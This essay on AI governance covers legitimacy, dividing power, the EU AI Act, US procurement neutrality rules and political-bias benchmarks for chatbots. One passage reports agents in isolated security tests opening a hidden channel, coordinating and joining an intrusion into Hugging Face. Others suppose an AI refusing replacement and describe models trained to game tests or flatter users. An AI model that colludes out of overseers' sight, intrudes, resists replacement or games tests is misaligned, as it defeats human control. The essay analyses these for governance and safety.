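Abiri treats legitimacy as a regulatory aim separate from alignment. Alignment is about whether a system pursues the right objectives safely, while legitimacy, in Abiri's sense of public acceptance, is about who had the right to set those objectives. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, shows the limits of good procedure. Its reasoned opinions can make moderation less arbitrary, but they do not justify Meta having so much power over speech.

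Abiri proposes three principles for regulators. Integration means that bodies the public already recognises, such as legislatures, should adopt the rules for AI. Familiarity means explaining those rules in forms people know and keeping a public record of changes. Contestation means giving people an impartial review and a real remedy. In the water case, the council would vote on the allocation rule in public, the authority would publish a plain guide to it, and the tribunal could correct both an award and the rule behind it. Letting the tribunal correct the rule is in tension with the ban on judges writing rules, but the tribunal could avoid this problem by striking down an unlawful rule and sending it back to the council.

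Acceptance is a risky target for a regulator, because people can accept an unjust system. Abiri cites research in China which found that the outward forms of law, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made online censorship seem more legitimate to the public, though fair treatment had a larger effect. Companies can create a similar danger by holding consultations and publishing policies that change nothing, which Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing". A regulator therefore has to ask whether an AI's power is justified as well as whether people accept it.

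### Diella, Albania's incorruptible minister

Albania's AI minister, Diella, is a good test of these ideas. Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that the appointment would make public tenders completely free of corruption. That promise is appealing in a country with a long history of procurement scandals, because software has no relatives to favour and no use for a bribe.

Diella had much less legal power than its title implied. The presidential decree of September 2025 made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running a virtual minister, so any authority Diella had came through him. Opposition politicians called the arrangement unconstitutional. Diella also received the title before most of the work, because Rama planned to transfer decisions on tenders from the ministries step by step.

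People also control the software. Diella began in early 2025 as an assistant on the government's website for public services, developed by the state agency AKSHI with Microsoft. In December 2025, the agency's director was put under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected rigging of public tenders. The suspicion fell on officials, not the software, but the case shows why it isn't enough that Diella cannot take a bribe. People still write the criteria for tenders, choose the data and maintain the system, and a corrupt person in any of those jobs could steer a contract.

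Dividing power would deal with this more directly than promising an incorruptible minister. Parliament could set the criteria for tenders, an agency outside the prime minister's control could run the software, and losing bidders could appeal to a body that can see the scores and the records behind them.

### Keeping final authority with people

Some people want humans to have the last word, in addition to a division of power. On 30 November 2026, in a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

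One argument for this view is that AI branches might not stay separate. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's internal security tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up tasks. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an AI legislature, executive and court could coordinate like this, they would be separate only formally. A human court would at least be harder to recruit through a hidden channel between agents.

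Another argument is that people can remove a human decision-maker whose judgement they distrust. Voters can replace the council, and the council can replace the AI. An AI with final authority could refuse to be replaced, and nobody could overrule it.

Humans can have final authority without deciding every case. Törnberg would have them set the goals and acceptable risks, answer to the people affected, and let agents work freely within those limits. The water authority could let its AI calculate thousands of awards while people write the rule, hear appeals and keep the power to switch the system off. It is harder to say whether a person should also approve each decision, a question that comes up again in arbitration.

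Human control of AI offers no protection if one person holds all of it. Sunstein recalls how the legal theorist Carl Schmitt defended Hitler's murder of hundreds of people in 1934. Schmitt claimed that the true leader is always also a judge, so Hitler's action was itself the highest justice. A prime minister with sole control of an obedient AI would satisfy a demand for human control and still have the concentration of power Madison feared. People who want humans to keep final authority therefore have good reason to want that authority divided among different people.

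### Institutions still depend on the people in them

Critics can reply that dividing power only moves the problem, because a constitution's protection still depends on the judgement of whoever fills the offices. Councillors can write a selfish rule, and a tribunal can be timid or prejudiced. Törnberg warns that appeals may repeat the original bias unless the people who hear them are truly independent.

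AgentCity's designers, Ruan and Zhang, concede much of this. Their system assumes that enough of the human adjudicators are competent and act in good faith. Otherwise, adjudication becomes a "rubber stamp". The designers acknowledge that if the adjudicators are compromised and most of the agents are hostile, the system has no defence left.

Supporters can answer that when power is divided, anyone who wants to abuse it needs more people to cooperate. In AgentCity, each adjudicator puts down a deposit, and together the deposits equal the value of the project. To bribe a panel of seven, someone would need to win over five members and cover their deposits, which would cost about 71 per cent of the project's value. But this calculation includes only money, and five adjudicators who share a political loyalty, or who fear the same minister, might do what the briber wants without being paid.

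The number of offices therefore matters less than whether the people in them have different interests and are free to disagree. Dividing power also reduces the need for good values more in some offices than in others. An AI that multiplies every claim by 900/1,400 hardly needs good values, because each claimant can check the calculation. A tribunal member, human or AI, needs them more when deciding whether a dialysis clinic counts as a hospital, because arithmetic cannot settle that question.

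## Where the stricter duty should begin

Almost everyone would agree that an AI that decides whether a dialysis clinic counts as a hospital should be impartial, while one that books a hotel room for a single traveller can take the traveller's side. Many systems fall between these two, and regulators need a test to decide which of them the stricter duty should cover.

A function test applies the stricter duty of impartiality to systems whose job is to allocate, rank or judge among people with competing claims. A power test applies it to systems with power over people who cannot realistically leave. A stakes test applies it to systems whose mistakes could do serious harm. The water authority's AI meets all three tests, but some other systems meet only one or two.

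| System | Chooses between claimants? | People unable to leave? | Serious harm from one error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge of an amateur photography contest | Yes | No | No |
| Software that keeps water pressure steady | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant that advises one patient on cancer treatment | No | No | Yes |
| Search ranking on a dominant marketplace | Yes | Yes, for many sellers | Seldom |

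Entrants in the photography contest could fairly complain if the AI favoured the sponsor's nephew, even if the prize is a tripod and there are plenty of other contests. So an AI can have a duty to be impartial even when little is at stake and people can go elsewhere, although few would expect a formal appeals process in such a case. The cancer patient has far more to lose but needs an assistant that is accurate and loyal, so high stakes are a reason for more care but not necessarily for impartiality.

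The stakes test also depends on how one counts. Expected harm is

*N* × *p* × *h*

where *N* is the number of decisions, *p* is the chance of an error and *h* is the harm each error does. Suppose an emergency service's AI ranks 10,000 calls a year and gets one in 1,000 dangerously wrong. That is ten dangerous errors a year. A chatbot that has a billion conversations a day, and costs the user a dollar in one of every 1,000, does $1 million of damage a day without making a single mistake worth complaining about. A regulator who looks at the worst single error would worry about the emergency service, and one who looks at the total might worry about both.

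### How the EU AI Act grades systems by use

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, requires transparency for others and leaves the rest mostly unregulated. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Lawmakers chose these areas because the stakes are high, but whether a particular system belongs on the list depends on its intended purpose, which is close to a test of what the system does.

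The infrastructure entry covers AI that serves as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this to components that directly protect people or property from physical harm, and only where a member state has formally identified the operator as critical. A water pressure sensor can qualify, but software that only makes a service more efficient does not, nor does a component designed solely to prevent "rights infringement". The entry may therefore not cover the AI that divides the district's water.

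The authority could not be certain of that. The current definition, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also covers a component whose failure would endanger health, safety or property. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this second route can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. An allocation error that left the hospital without water might count. But the Commission's draft excludes a system that forecasts imbalances in a power grid, even though its malfunction could disrupt supply, because the link to harm is not direct enough. And an AI that favours the farms as its designers intended has not malfunctioned.

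The entry on essential services is much closer to the water case. It covers AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, as well as credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the ranking of emergency calls and patients. The European Commission includes systems that rank applicants for social housing or share out limited hours of home care. These are claims problems, where there isn't enough to meet every claim. But the benefits entry protects only human beings, and it excludes systems that assess companies' claims for reimbursement. It would cover a household that applies for help with its water bill, but not a farming company that wants more water.

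The justice entry is almost a pure function test. AI that helps a judge interpret the facts or apply the law is high-risk, but tools used by the parties' own lawyers are not. A court-appointed expert can fall under the entry, while one hired by a party does not. Barry's test supports this division between partial advocates and an impartial judge. For disputes outside court, the Act adds something like a power test. An arbitrator's AI is high-risk if the outcome binds at least one party, but a mediator's is not if both parties are free to reject the proposal.

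Having a person sign off on the results does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Providers can claim an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people. The Commission's draft would exempt a chatbot that gives a benefits officer an applicant's age, but not one that answers the officer's legal questions about whether the applicant qualifies.

### Which of the Act's duties concern impartiality

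Most of the duties on high-risk systems have more to do with safety, accuracy and traceability than with favouritism.

| Duty | What it mainly protects | Help against favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, accuracy and security | Safety and reliability | Little, since a system can apply a partial rule accurately |
| Checks of data for bias | Health, safety and equal treatment | Catches unlawful discrimination, but not favours to friends |
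| Documentation and logs | Traceability | Lets an auditor reconstruct an award |
| Human oversight | Safety and rights | Depends on the overseer's own impartiality |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | People whom the system affects | Makes some users identify risks to particular groups in advance |
| Explanation of individual decisions | Ability to challenge a decision | Gives the losing side reasons |

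Judges and officials must give reasons, show no favour and have no stake in the outcome. The Act covers the first duty fairly well. It covers the second only in part, because giving the reservoir manager's cousin extra water need not involve discrimination by race, sex or religion. It doesn't cover the third, since none of its requirements would make an authority replace a supplier that earns a fee on every unit of water the farms receive.

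The rules that would help most with impartiality also leave out infrastructure. Public bodies and some private firms must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, but AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* shows that systems listed under infrastructure are exempt. The right to an explanation has the same exception. The law firm activemind.legal infers that legislators thought the main risk from infrastructure lay elsewhere. That is reasonable for a burst pipe but not for a drought, when somebody has to decide who gets water.

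Authorities can still look for bias voluntarily. The European Union's 2026 amendments let organisations process sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias in systems outside the high-risk class. One stated reason is that biased scoring of permit applications can exclude groups from public services.

The same amendments postponed the high-risk duties. Those for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A ministry that installs an AI in early 2027 to rank housing applicants could therefore have more than three years before the duties apply. Legislators blamed the delay partly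 on missing technical standards. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### Neutral carriers and partisan editors

Long before AI, courts and legislatures had to decide when private businesses must treat customers alike. English courts required ferrymen, innkeepers and carriers who served the public to serve anyone at a reasonable price. This duty, known as common carriage, still binds railways and telephone companies in the United States. The Communications Act of 1934 bars telephone companies from "unjust or unreasonable discrimination", which still allows reasonable differences in treatment. Similarly, a railway can charge more for a heavier crate, but it can't charge more because it dislikes the sender.

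Net neutrality extends the idea to internet providers, which may not block or slow traffic according to who sent it. The EU's 2015 regulation lets providers treat types of traffic differently for technical reasons, such as a video call tolerating less delay than an email, but not for commercial reasons. As with putting hospitals first, priority depends on the use rather than the user's identity. The United States currently has no federal equivalent. The Federal Communications Commission restored its net neutrality rules in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, holding that broadband is not the kind of service that carrier duties cover. California and some other states have their own laws.

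The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Since March 2024 the first gatekeepers have had to rank products on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and have not been allowed to place their own above similar ones from competitors. This ban resembles the rule that invalidated Lord Cottenham's judgment, because a marketplace that ranks its own products against competitors' has a stake in the result. In September 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a €2.4 billion fine on Google, under older competition law, for favouring its own shopping service in search results. In March 2025 regulators reached a preliminary view that Google Search was also breaking the newer ban.

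American platforms reply that ranking is a form of speech. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court reasoned that a company compiling a feed makes editorial choices, as a newspaper does, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. The Court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was constitutional, because the lower courts had focused on the main feeds and neglected the laws' other applications, such as direct messages.

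The majority also did not decide whether the protection covers feeds that respond only to what users do online. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a concurring opinion whether the protection would weaken if a company let an AI decide for itself which posts were hateful. As a company leaves more of these decisions to AI, it may become harder to identify an editor whose speech the Constitution protects.

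This argument is strong for a news feed but much weaker for a utility, because a grid operator that cuts off a district is not expressing an opinion. The ruling also concerns what governments can demand as regulators, whereas the federal rules on ideological neutrality in AI apply to models that US agencies buy.

### How Pittsburgh's traffic lights share out green time

Traffic control is a well-documented use of AI in infrastructure. In 2012 a Carnegie Mellon University team led by Stephen Smith installed a system called Surtrac at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. Sensors detect approaching vehicles, and a computer at each junction works out the sequence of green lights that should minimise total delay. It sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way and revises its plan every few seconds. In the pilot, travel times fell by about a quarter and waiting times by about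 40 per cent.

People decide where to install the traffic control system, what it should minimise, and the shortest and longest green light for each direction, but nobody approves each change of the lights. When there is too little green time, people on the quieter road usually wait longer.

Suppose 20 cars, each with only a driver, approach on the main road while a bus with 40 passengers waits on a side street. Stopping the cars for ten seconds causes 200 vehicle-seconds of delay, and stopping the bus causes ten, so a system that counts vehicles lets the cars through. A system that counts people compares 200 person-seconds for the cars with 400 for the bus and lets the bus go first. Neither rule favours anyone's relatives, but choosing between them is a political decision, like choosing between the three water rules, and it is easy to overlook when the setting is called "minimise delay".

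A European version could be high-risk under the AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* lists a system that adjusts traffic lights and another that gives some road users priority. The reasons it gives are collisions, gridlock and delayed ambulances, all of which fall under the stakes test. The function test would add the question of whether people on side streets get a fair share of green time, and so would the power test, at least for residents who have no other way home.

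### A chatbot, a minister's agent and a marketplace's shopper

A chatbot with a billion users spends most of its time as a personal agent. Judged by function, it can take a tenant's side in a letter to a landlord and a landlord's side in the next conversation. The power test gives a mixed result, since users can switch to a competitor but nobody can opt out of the result of an election the chatbot has swayed. Most conversations have low stakes, but the total across all of them is enormous.

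EU law reflects this ambiguity. In the European Commission's draft, being able to influence votes does not make a general chatbot high-risk unless it is intended to do so. A chatbot that declines to give voting advice or sticks to neutral facts about elections is outside this class. But the European Union's amendments do take size into account. They let the Commission supervise AI systems that count as very large online platforms or search engines, a status that starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU, because of their reach and potential for large social harm.

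For a chatbot, the stricter duty fits best with any slant that every copy shares. A tenant's letter can stay one-sided.

The minister's personal agent is a harder case because it may draft a party speech, choose a birthday present and shortlist companies for a grant, all in one morning. The function test requires impartiality only for the shortlist. A power test based only on who the user is would also require it for the birthday present, which is absurd. The stakes test would cover the shortlist if the grant were large, but it might also cover the speech, which is meant to take sides.

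Even so, applying the function test task by task requires someone to notice when the task changes. The agent's developer probably never intended it to award grants, and the provider's intention is the first consideration under the AI Act. A body that gives a general system a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, but a minister typing a quick question may not realise this has happened. The agent also has information about the minister's friends and donors, so it would be safer for the department's own system to prepare the shortlist, with no access to the minister's private messages.

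A shopping agent built by a marketplace serves a shopper and ranks sellers. It functions as a personal agent, so it owes the shopper loyalty. Loyalty often leads to the same result as impartiality between sellers, because a shopper who wants the best kettle under $40 has no reason to care who sells it. But if the shopper prefers the marketplace's own brand, the agent should favour that brand, and the other sellers have no grounds to complain.

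The problem arises because the marketplace has a stake in which product the shopper buys. Suppose its own kettle and a competitor's are equally good and cost the same, and the agent picks the marketplace's kettle every time. No shopper loses anything, so the agent would pass both a loyalty rule and a stakes test that considers only shoppers. But the competitor may lose its business. Under the power test, that loss matters if the marketplace is so dominant that sellers cannot leave. The Digital Markets Act can regulate virtual assistants, so its ban on self-preferencing could apply to such an agent if the company and the service qualify. Giving the shopper control of the agent, as Kapoor and colleagues propose, would remove much of the conflict.

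The cases suggest that a system's function is the best guide to whether it must avoid favouring a party. They also suggest that power over people who cannot leave strengthens the case for requiring public reasons and a right of appeal, and that the stakes help determine how much checking is worthwhile.

### What evidence would favour one test

That division of labour could be wrong. The function test relies on how companies label their systems, and they have an incentive to choose labels that avoid the stricter duties. Providers that claim an exemption from the high-risk class must still register the system in an EU database. Once the duties apply, researchers could compare exempt systems with similar high-risk ones, for example by swapping the names on applications. If the exempt systems showed just as much favouritism, that would count against sorting systems by their declared function.

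The power test predicts that favouritism does more damage where people can't easily leave. Researchers could study sellers who gain access to a second large marketplace, and measure how far the first marketplace ranks its own products above comparable ones before and after the sellers gain that access. If the gap shrank once sellers could leave, the ability to leave would be doing much to limit favouritism. If it stayed the same, regulators would have more reason to examine the ranking itself, whoever runs it.

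The important evidence for the stakes test is whether small unfairnesses add up. An applicant can easily recover from losing one minor ranking. But if the same people lose hundreds because many companies use the same model, a test that considers one decision at a time would miss most of the harm.

Regulators could also try all three tests on past cases. Suppose that 20 of 100 systems later proved to favour someone improperly. The function test flags 50 systems, including 18 of the 20, while the power test flags 30, including 15. The function test causes 32 needless audits and misses two bad systems, while the power test causes 15 and misses five. If missing a bad system does as much harm as ten needless audits, the function test is better, with total harm equal to 52 needless audits against 65. If a miss does only as much harm as five needless audits, the power test is slightly better, at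 40 against 42.

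## Whether neutrality can be defined and measured

Auditors can look for favouritism in a system's decisions only once it has made some, but a government buying an AI system would rather know in advance whether the system favours one side. The United States has made neutrality a condition of purchase. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It tells federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, whose developers followed two principles.

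"Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

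The order's neutrality principle does not require full neutrality. A developer can comply by disclosing a built-in judgment, for example by showing the buyer the standing instructions it gives the model. The ban covers only deliberate slant, although a model can also pick up unintended slant from its training data. The only "ideological dogma" the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), so its account of neutrality starts from an objection to one side's views.

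### What vendors have to show

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend and buy, turned the order into purchasing rules that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats both principles but drops the example of DEI. Agencies must ask every vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
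- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

A vendor could supply all four without having tested its model for political bias. Agencies may ask for more if the planned use warrants it, including the vendor's results on pairs of political prompts. OMB also accepts that the principles matter more in some jobs than in others. For a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for instance, truth-seeking matters more than neutrality.

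Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. A vendor that refuses to correct a breach can lose its contract, and the order would then make it pay for removing the system. Two weeks after the deadline, Hickok (2026) wrote in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the administration had not yet imposed any such penalty. Agencies kept using Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, after a coalition that included Hickok's organisation complained about answers that repeated Holocaust denial talking points. Hickok also objects that vendors evaluate their own models and receive the complaints about them.

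Since then, there seem to have been no reports of a contract being ended for breaching the principles. The government tried to ban Anthropic in 2026, but that followed a dispute over military use of the company's models. A federal district judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

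The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has since softened its contract terms. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a June draft that still required vendors to follow the "unbiased AI principles". Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the version that took effect on 19 October mostly drops that phrase. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time.

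The Pentagon was stricter. On 20 October it told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them template contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Buyers can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

### The Washington Post's test of six models

A government that runs its own tests has to decide what counts as bias. In mid-2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six leading models and sorted each answer by whether it gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and another whether the government should decide what classes colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". The results in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political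 questions* correspond to 30 answers per model.

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Answers out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 21 |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 2 |

Gemini gave both sides in all its other answers. GPT-5.5 gave only one purely right-leaning answer. Even Arya, which Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, leaned left more often than right. With so few questions, small differences between models mean little. Claude and Grok, for example, differ by a single answer.

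Grok's answer on trans rights was purely right-leaning and matched Musk's public position. The Decoder suspects that someone adjusted the model on that topic. If so, the slant was deliberate, and the order forbids deliberate slant of this kind unless users can see it.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the results depended heavily on how the Post asked. The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, and not to give "the essay" a title. The replication removed these instructions, then dropped questions about fringe positions, including the one about conquest. It kept only questions on which at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

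| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

An agency's own instructions to a model may therefore matter as much as which model it buys.

Presenting both sides is also a weak standard. A reader of the replication pointed out that a model could always mention both sides and still choose the left-wing policy every time. Stricter scoring of the same answers showed something close to this. With the instructions and fringe questions removed, GPT-5.5 gave both sides' arguments 81 per cent of the time, but 73 per cent of its answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 30 per cent of Claude's. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored the answers, with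 spot checks by the replication's author, so the scores may be biased by some of the same leanings they were meant to measure.

Balance can also conflict with accuracy. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest (that it could strengthen the American economy), and this helped its score. On subjects such as climate change, a model that reports the scientific evidence will sound left-wing to many Americans. The order requires both truth and neutrality but does not specify which takes priority when they conflict.

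### What policy answers reveal about a system that decides cases

None of the Post's questions required a model to decide anything about a particular person. Suppose the water authority's AI argues for farm subsidies when asked about them and mentions no objections. It would do badly on the Post's test, yet it might still multiply every claim by 900/1,400. Another model might discuss subsidies with perfect balance but accept late claims only from farms. The second model would score higher on the Post's test, but the hospital would be much better off with the first.

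An AI's political leanings can affect decisions most where the rule is vague. Suppose an authority receives 1,000 household claims. Arithmetic settles 900 of them, and the other 100 depend on words such as "hardship". If the AI's politics change the result in one in ten of the vague cases, ten households get the wrong result. That is only 1 per cent of all claims, and an audit of the arithmetic would miss all ten.

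Policy answers are better evidence about systems that write for officials. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, mention an AI that summarises bills for North Dakota's Legislative Council and another that helps the Los Angeles Superior Court with research and drafting. A bill summary that omits the best argument on one side fails in much the same way as the Post's one-sided answers. The 30-word limit is unrealistic for ordinary conversation but may be realistic here, because an official with 200 bills to read might want summaries that short. Frazier and Reddie worry that constant exposure to one model's framing could gradually change how officials see a problem.

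### Maximum equal approval

To measure slant from the political centre, someone has to decide where the centre is. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes asking the opposing sides instead. Stray, a senior scientist at the research centre CHAI, argues that a neutral AI may sometimes change people's minds. Developers could train a model to have no effect on how people vote, but it would have to hide good arguments from anyone they might persuade.

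Under Stray's rule, called maximum equal approval, researchers show people in each camp several possible answers to a controversial question. They ask people whether each answer fairly represents their view alongside others, rather than whether they agree with it. Suppose two camps respond as follows.

| Answer | Camp 1 approves | Camp 2 approves | Average | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
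| B | 60% | 58% | 59% | 58% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rule picks B, because its lower figure is the highest. In symbols, it chooses the answer *x* with the largest value of

min(*a*₁(*x*), *a*₂(*x*))

where *a*₁(*x*) is the share of the first camp that approves and *a*₂(*x*) the share of the second. The average would favour A, even though most of the second camp finds that answer unfair. Stray also describes the goal as the same percentage approving on each side, which would favour C if taken literally. But both camps rate B above C, so choosing C would make both less satisfied just to close a gap of two points.

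The size of each camp doesn't affect the result, which protects minorities but makes it very important which groups count as camps. Suppose researchers add a third camp, which approves A at 30 per cent, B at 20 and C at 45. The lowest approval figures for A, B and C are now 30, 20 and 45 per cent, so the rule switches to C, even though the wording of the answers hasn't changed.

Software can find camps by grouping people with similar opinions, but someone has to decide which camps are large enough or affected enough to include. Stray thinks three to five camps may be the practical limit, and warns that an attacker could plant false data to make a fringe view look popular.

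Respect for every camp is harder to defend when one is wrong about the facts. Stray would normally leave flat-earth arguments out of an answer about the shape of the earth. But if the user believes them, or an important policy depends on the question, Stray would include the best ones and hope they fail on their merits.

That works if the mistaken camp accepts an accurate description of its view alongside the evidence against it, but the camp may not. Suppose many farmers wrongly believe that the reservoir is full. An answer that reports their belief and then the gauge reading wins approval from 25 per cent of those farmers and 90 per cent of everyone else. An answer that treats the water level as an open question wins approval from 55 per cent of those farmers and 60 per cent of everyone else, so the rule selects it, although it misleads people. One remedy is to exclude answers that misstate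 the evidence, then apply the rule to the rest. But somebody has to judge the evidence first, and on heated subjects the camps will dispute that judgement too.

Even the best answer may please few people. Partisans tend to see careful news reports as biased against them, and Stray accepts that on a question such as the war in Gaza, the highest approval an answer could get equally from each side might be only 20 per cent.

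The rule works better for explanations than for decisions. The losing side in a water dispute will seldom approve of the award, and the authority should not choose awards by their popularity among the claimants. But it could ask both sides whether the written decision stated their case fairly. If 70 per cent of winners and 30 per cent of losers said yes, the authority would have reason to examine how the AI describes the arguments it rejects.

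### Public reasoning fidelity

Frazier and Reddie would instead measure "public reasoning fidelity" by comparing a model with members of the public who have worked through the same cases. For each area of government, such as policing or the courts, a committee of experts and members of the public would write hypothetical cases and keep them sealed until the test. A panel drawn by lot, and balanced to mirror the relevant population, would read the facts and competing arguments, then give its own decisions and reasons. The models would get the same materials.

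A model would earn a high score only if it reached outcomes similar to the panel's for similar reasons. Suppose that over 100 cases, one model matches the panel's outcome 90 times but its reasons only 45 times, while another matches the outcome 80 times and the reasons 70 times. If outcomes and reasons counted equally, the second model would score higher, at 75 to 67.5. The proposal doesn't fix the weights, but it includes reasons because they shape later cases and let people see what they can challenge.

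This test is closer to a governing AI's work than a policy quiz is, because the model has to make decisions. But as Frazier and Reddie acknowledge, it measures agreement with the public rather than fairness. If the panel gets ten of 100 cases wrong, a model that decides every case correctly agrees with the panel 90 times, while a model that repeats the panel's mistakes agrees all 100 times.

Frazier and Reddie also expect developers to train for the test once government contracts depend on it. Sealed cases make that harder, since nobody can practise on the exact questions. But a developer could still train a model to guess what panels generally like. Frazier and Reddie compare this to the flattery that chatbots already show their users. And if every agency bought the model that sounded most like the public, officials might hear too few unusual ideas.

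The public has no single view on abortion or gun control for a model to match, and an average of the two camps' views would describe almost nobody. For such questions, the test would be whether a model can present the strongest case for each side without regularly favouring one, which is close to Stray's aim. On technical questions, such as how much capital banks must hold, a lay panel will probably follow the most persuasive expert, so the score would partly measure agreement with the committee that prepared the materials.

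It is hard for a government to rig a lottery, but someone still chooses the population it draws from. For immigration cases, Frazier and Reddie want panels that reflect the communities that appear before immigration courts. A panel that mirrored the water district would contain many householders and perhaps no dialysis patients. To protect the committees from political control, Frazier and Reddie propose a commission whose members would serve staggered six-year terms, with no party holding more than a bare majority of seats.

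They say their main purpose is to reveal where a model's reasoning differs from the public's, and officials could then decide that the law or the evidence justifies the difference. This purpose is easier to defend than their proposal to give the model whose reasoning is closest to the public's a significant advantage in procurement, because the advantage would penalise justified differences too.

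### Whether any system can be neutral

All these measures depend on somebody's choice of questions, camps or panels, which supports the claim that full neutrality is impossible. Any useful answer has to leave out most facts, and choosing which to keep requires a view of what matters, which people with different politics disagree about. Stray accepts that AI systems "can't and shouldn't be value-free", and cites research in which models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to when asked in Armenian and in Azerbaijani.

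The political centre moves as well. According to the replication, American conservatives have adopted positions, such as support for tariffs, that many of them recently opposed. A model that kept giving the same answers would appear to move left.

The usual reply is that some systems are still more even-handed than others. One way to compare them is to give each model the same task from opposite sides, such as defending and attacking a policy, and check whether it does both equally well. Anthropic's *Political even-handedness* describes a test of this kind with thousands of prompts. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports scores ranging from 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66 per cent for Llama 4, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94 and GPT-5 at 89.

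Anthropic designed that test and makes one of the top models, so the small gaps near the top deserve little weight. AI models also did the grading, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that two graders applied the same instructions differently. Claude sometimes marked a model down for giving one side a less persuasive answer when the other grader did not. These problems are less likely to account for the 31-point gap between Gemini and Llama.

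Rankings can also reverse when the definition of neutrality changes. Vetto, a little-known benchmarking site, tests whether models hold a steady position when a user with strong political views repeatedly presses them. Grok 4.3 came first with 72 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 30, although Gemini had easily won the Post's test. A model that readily presents both sides may also give way easily to a user who argues with it.

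But some comparisons give the same result across different tests. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5.5 in the Post's test, under every condition of the replication, and on Vetto's measure. That agreement is decent evidence of a real difference between the two models, even though none of the tests defines neutrality perfectly.

The impossibility argument therefore means no one can promise that a model is simply neutral, though the order seems to require such a promise. An agency can still reject a model that is clearly more slanted than its competitors on a measure suited to the job, but current rules offer little guidance on that choice. Frazier and Reddie point out that it remains unclear how much slant should disqualify a model.

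### Testing whether the scores predict fair decisions

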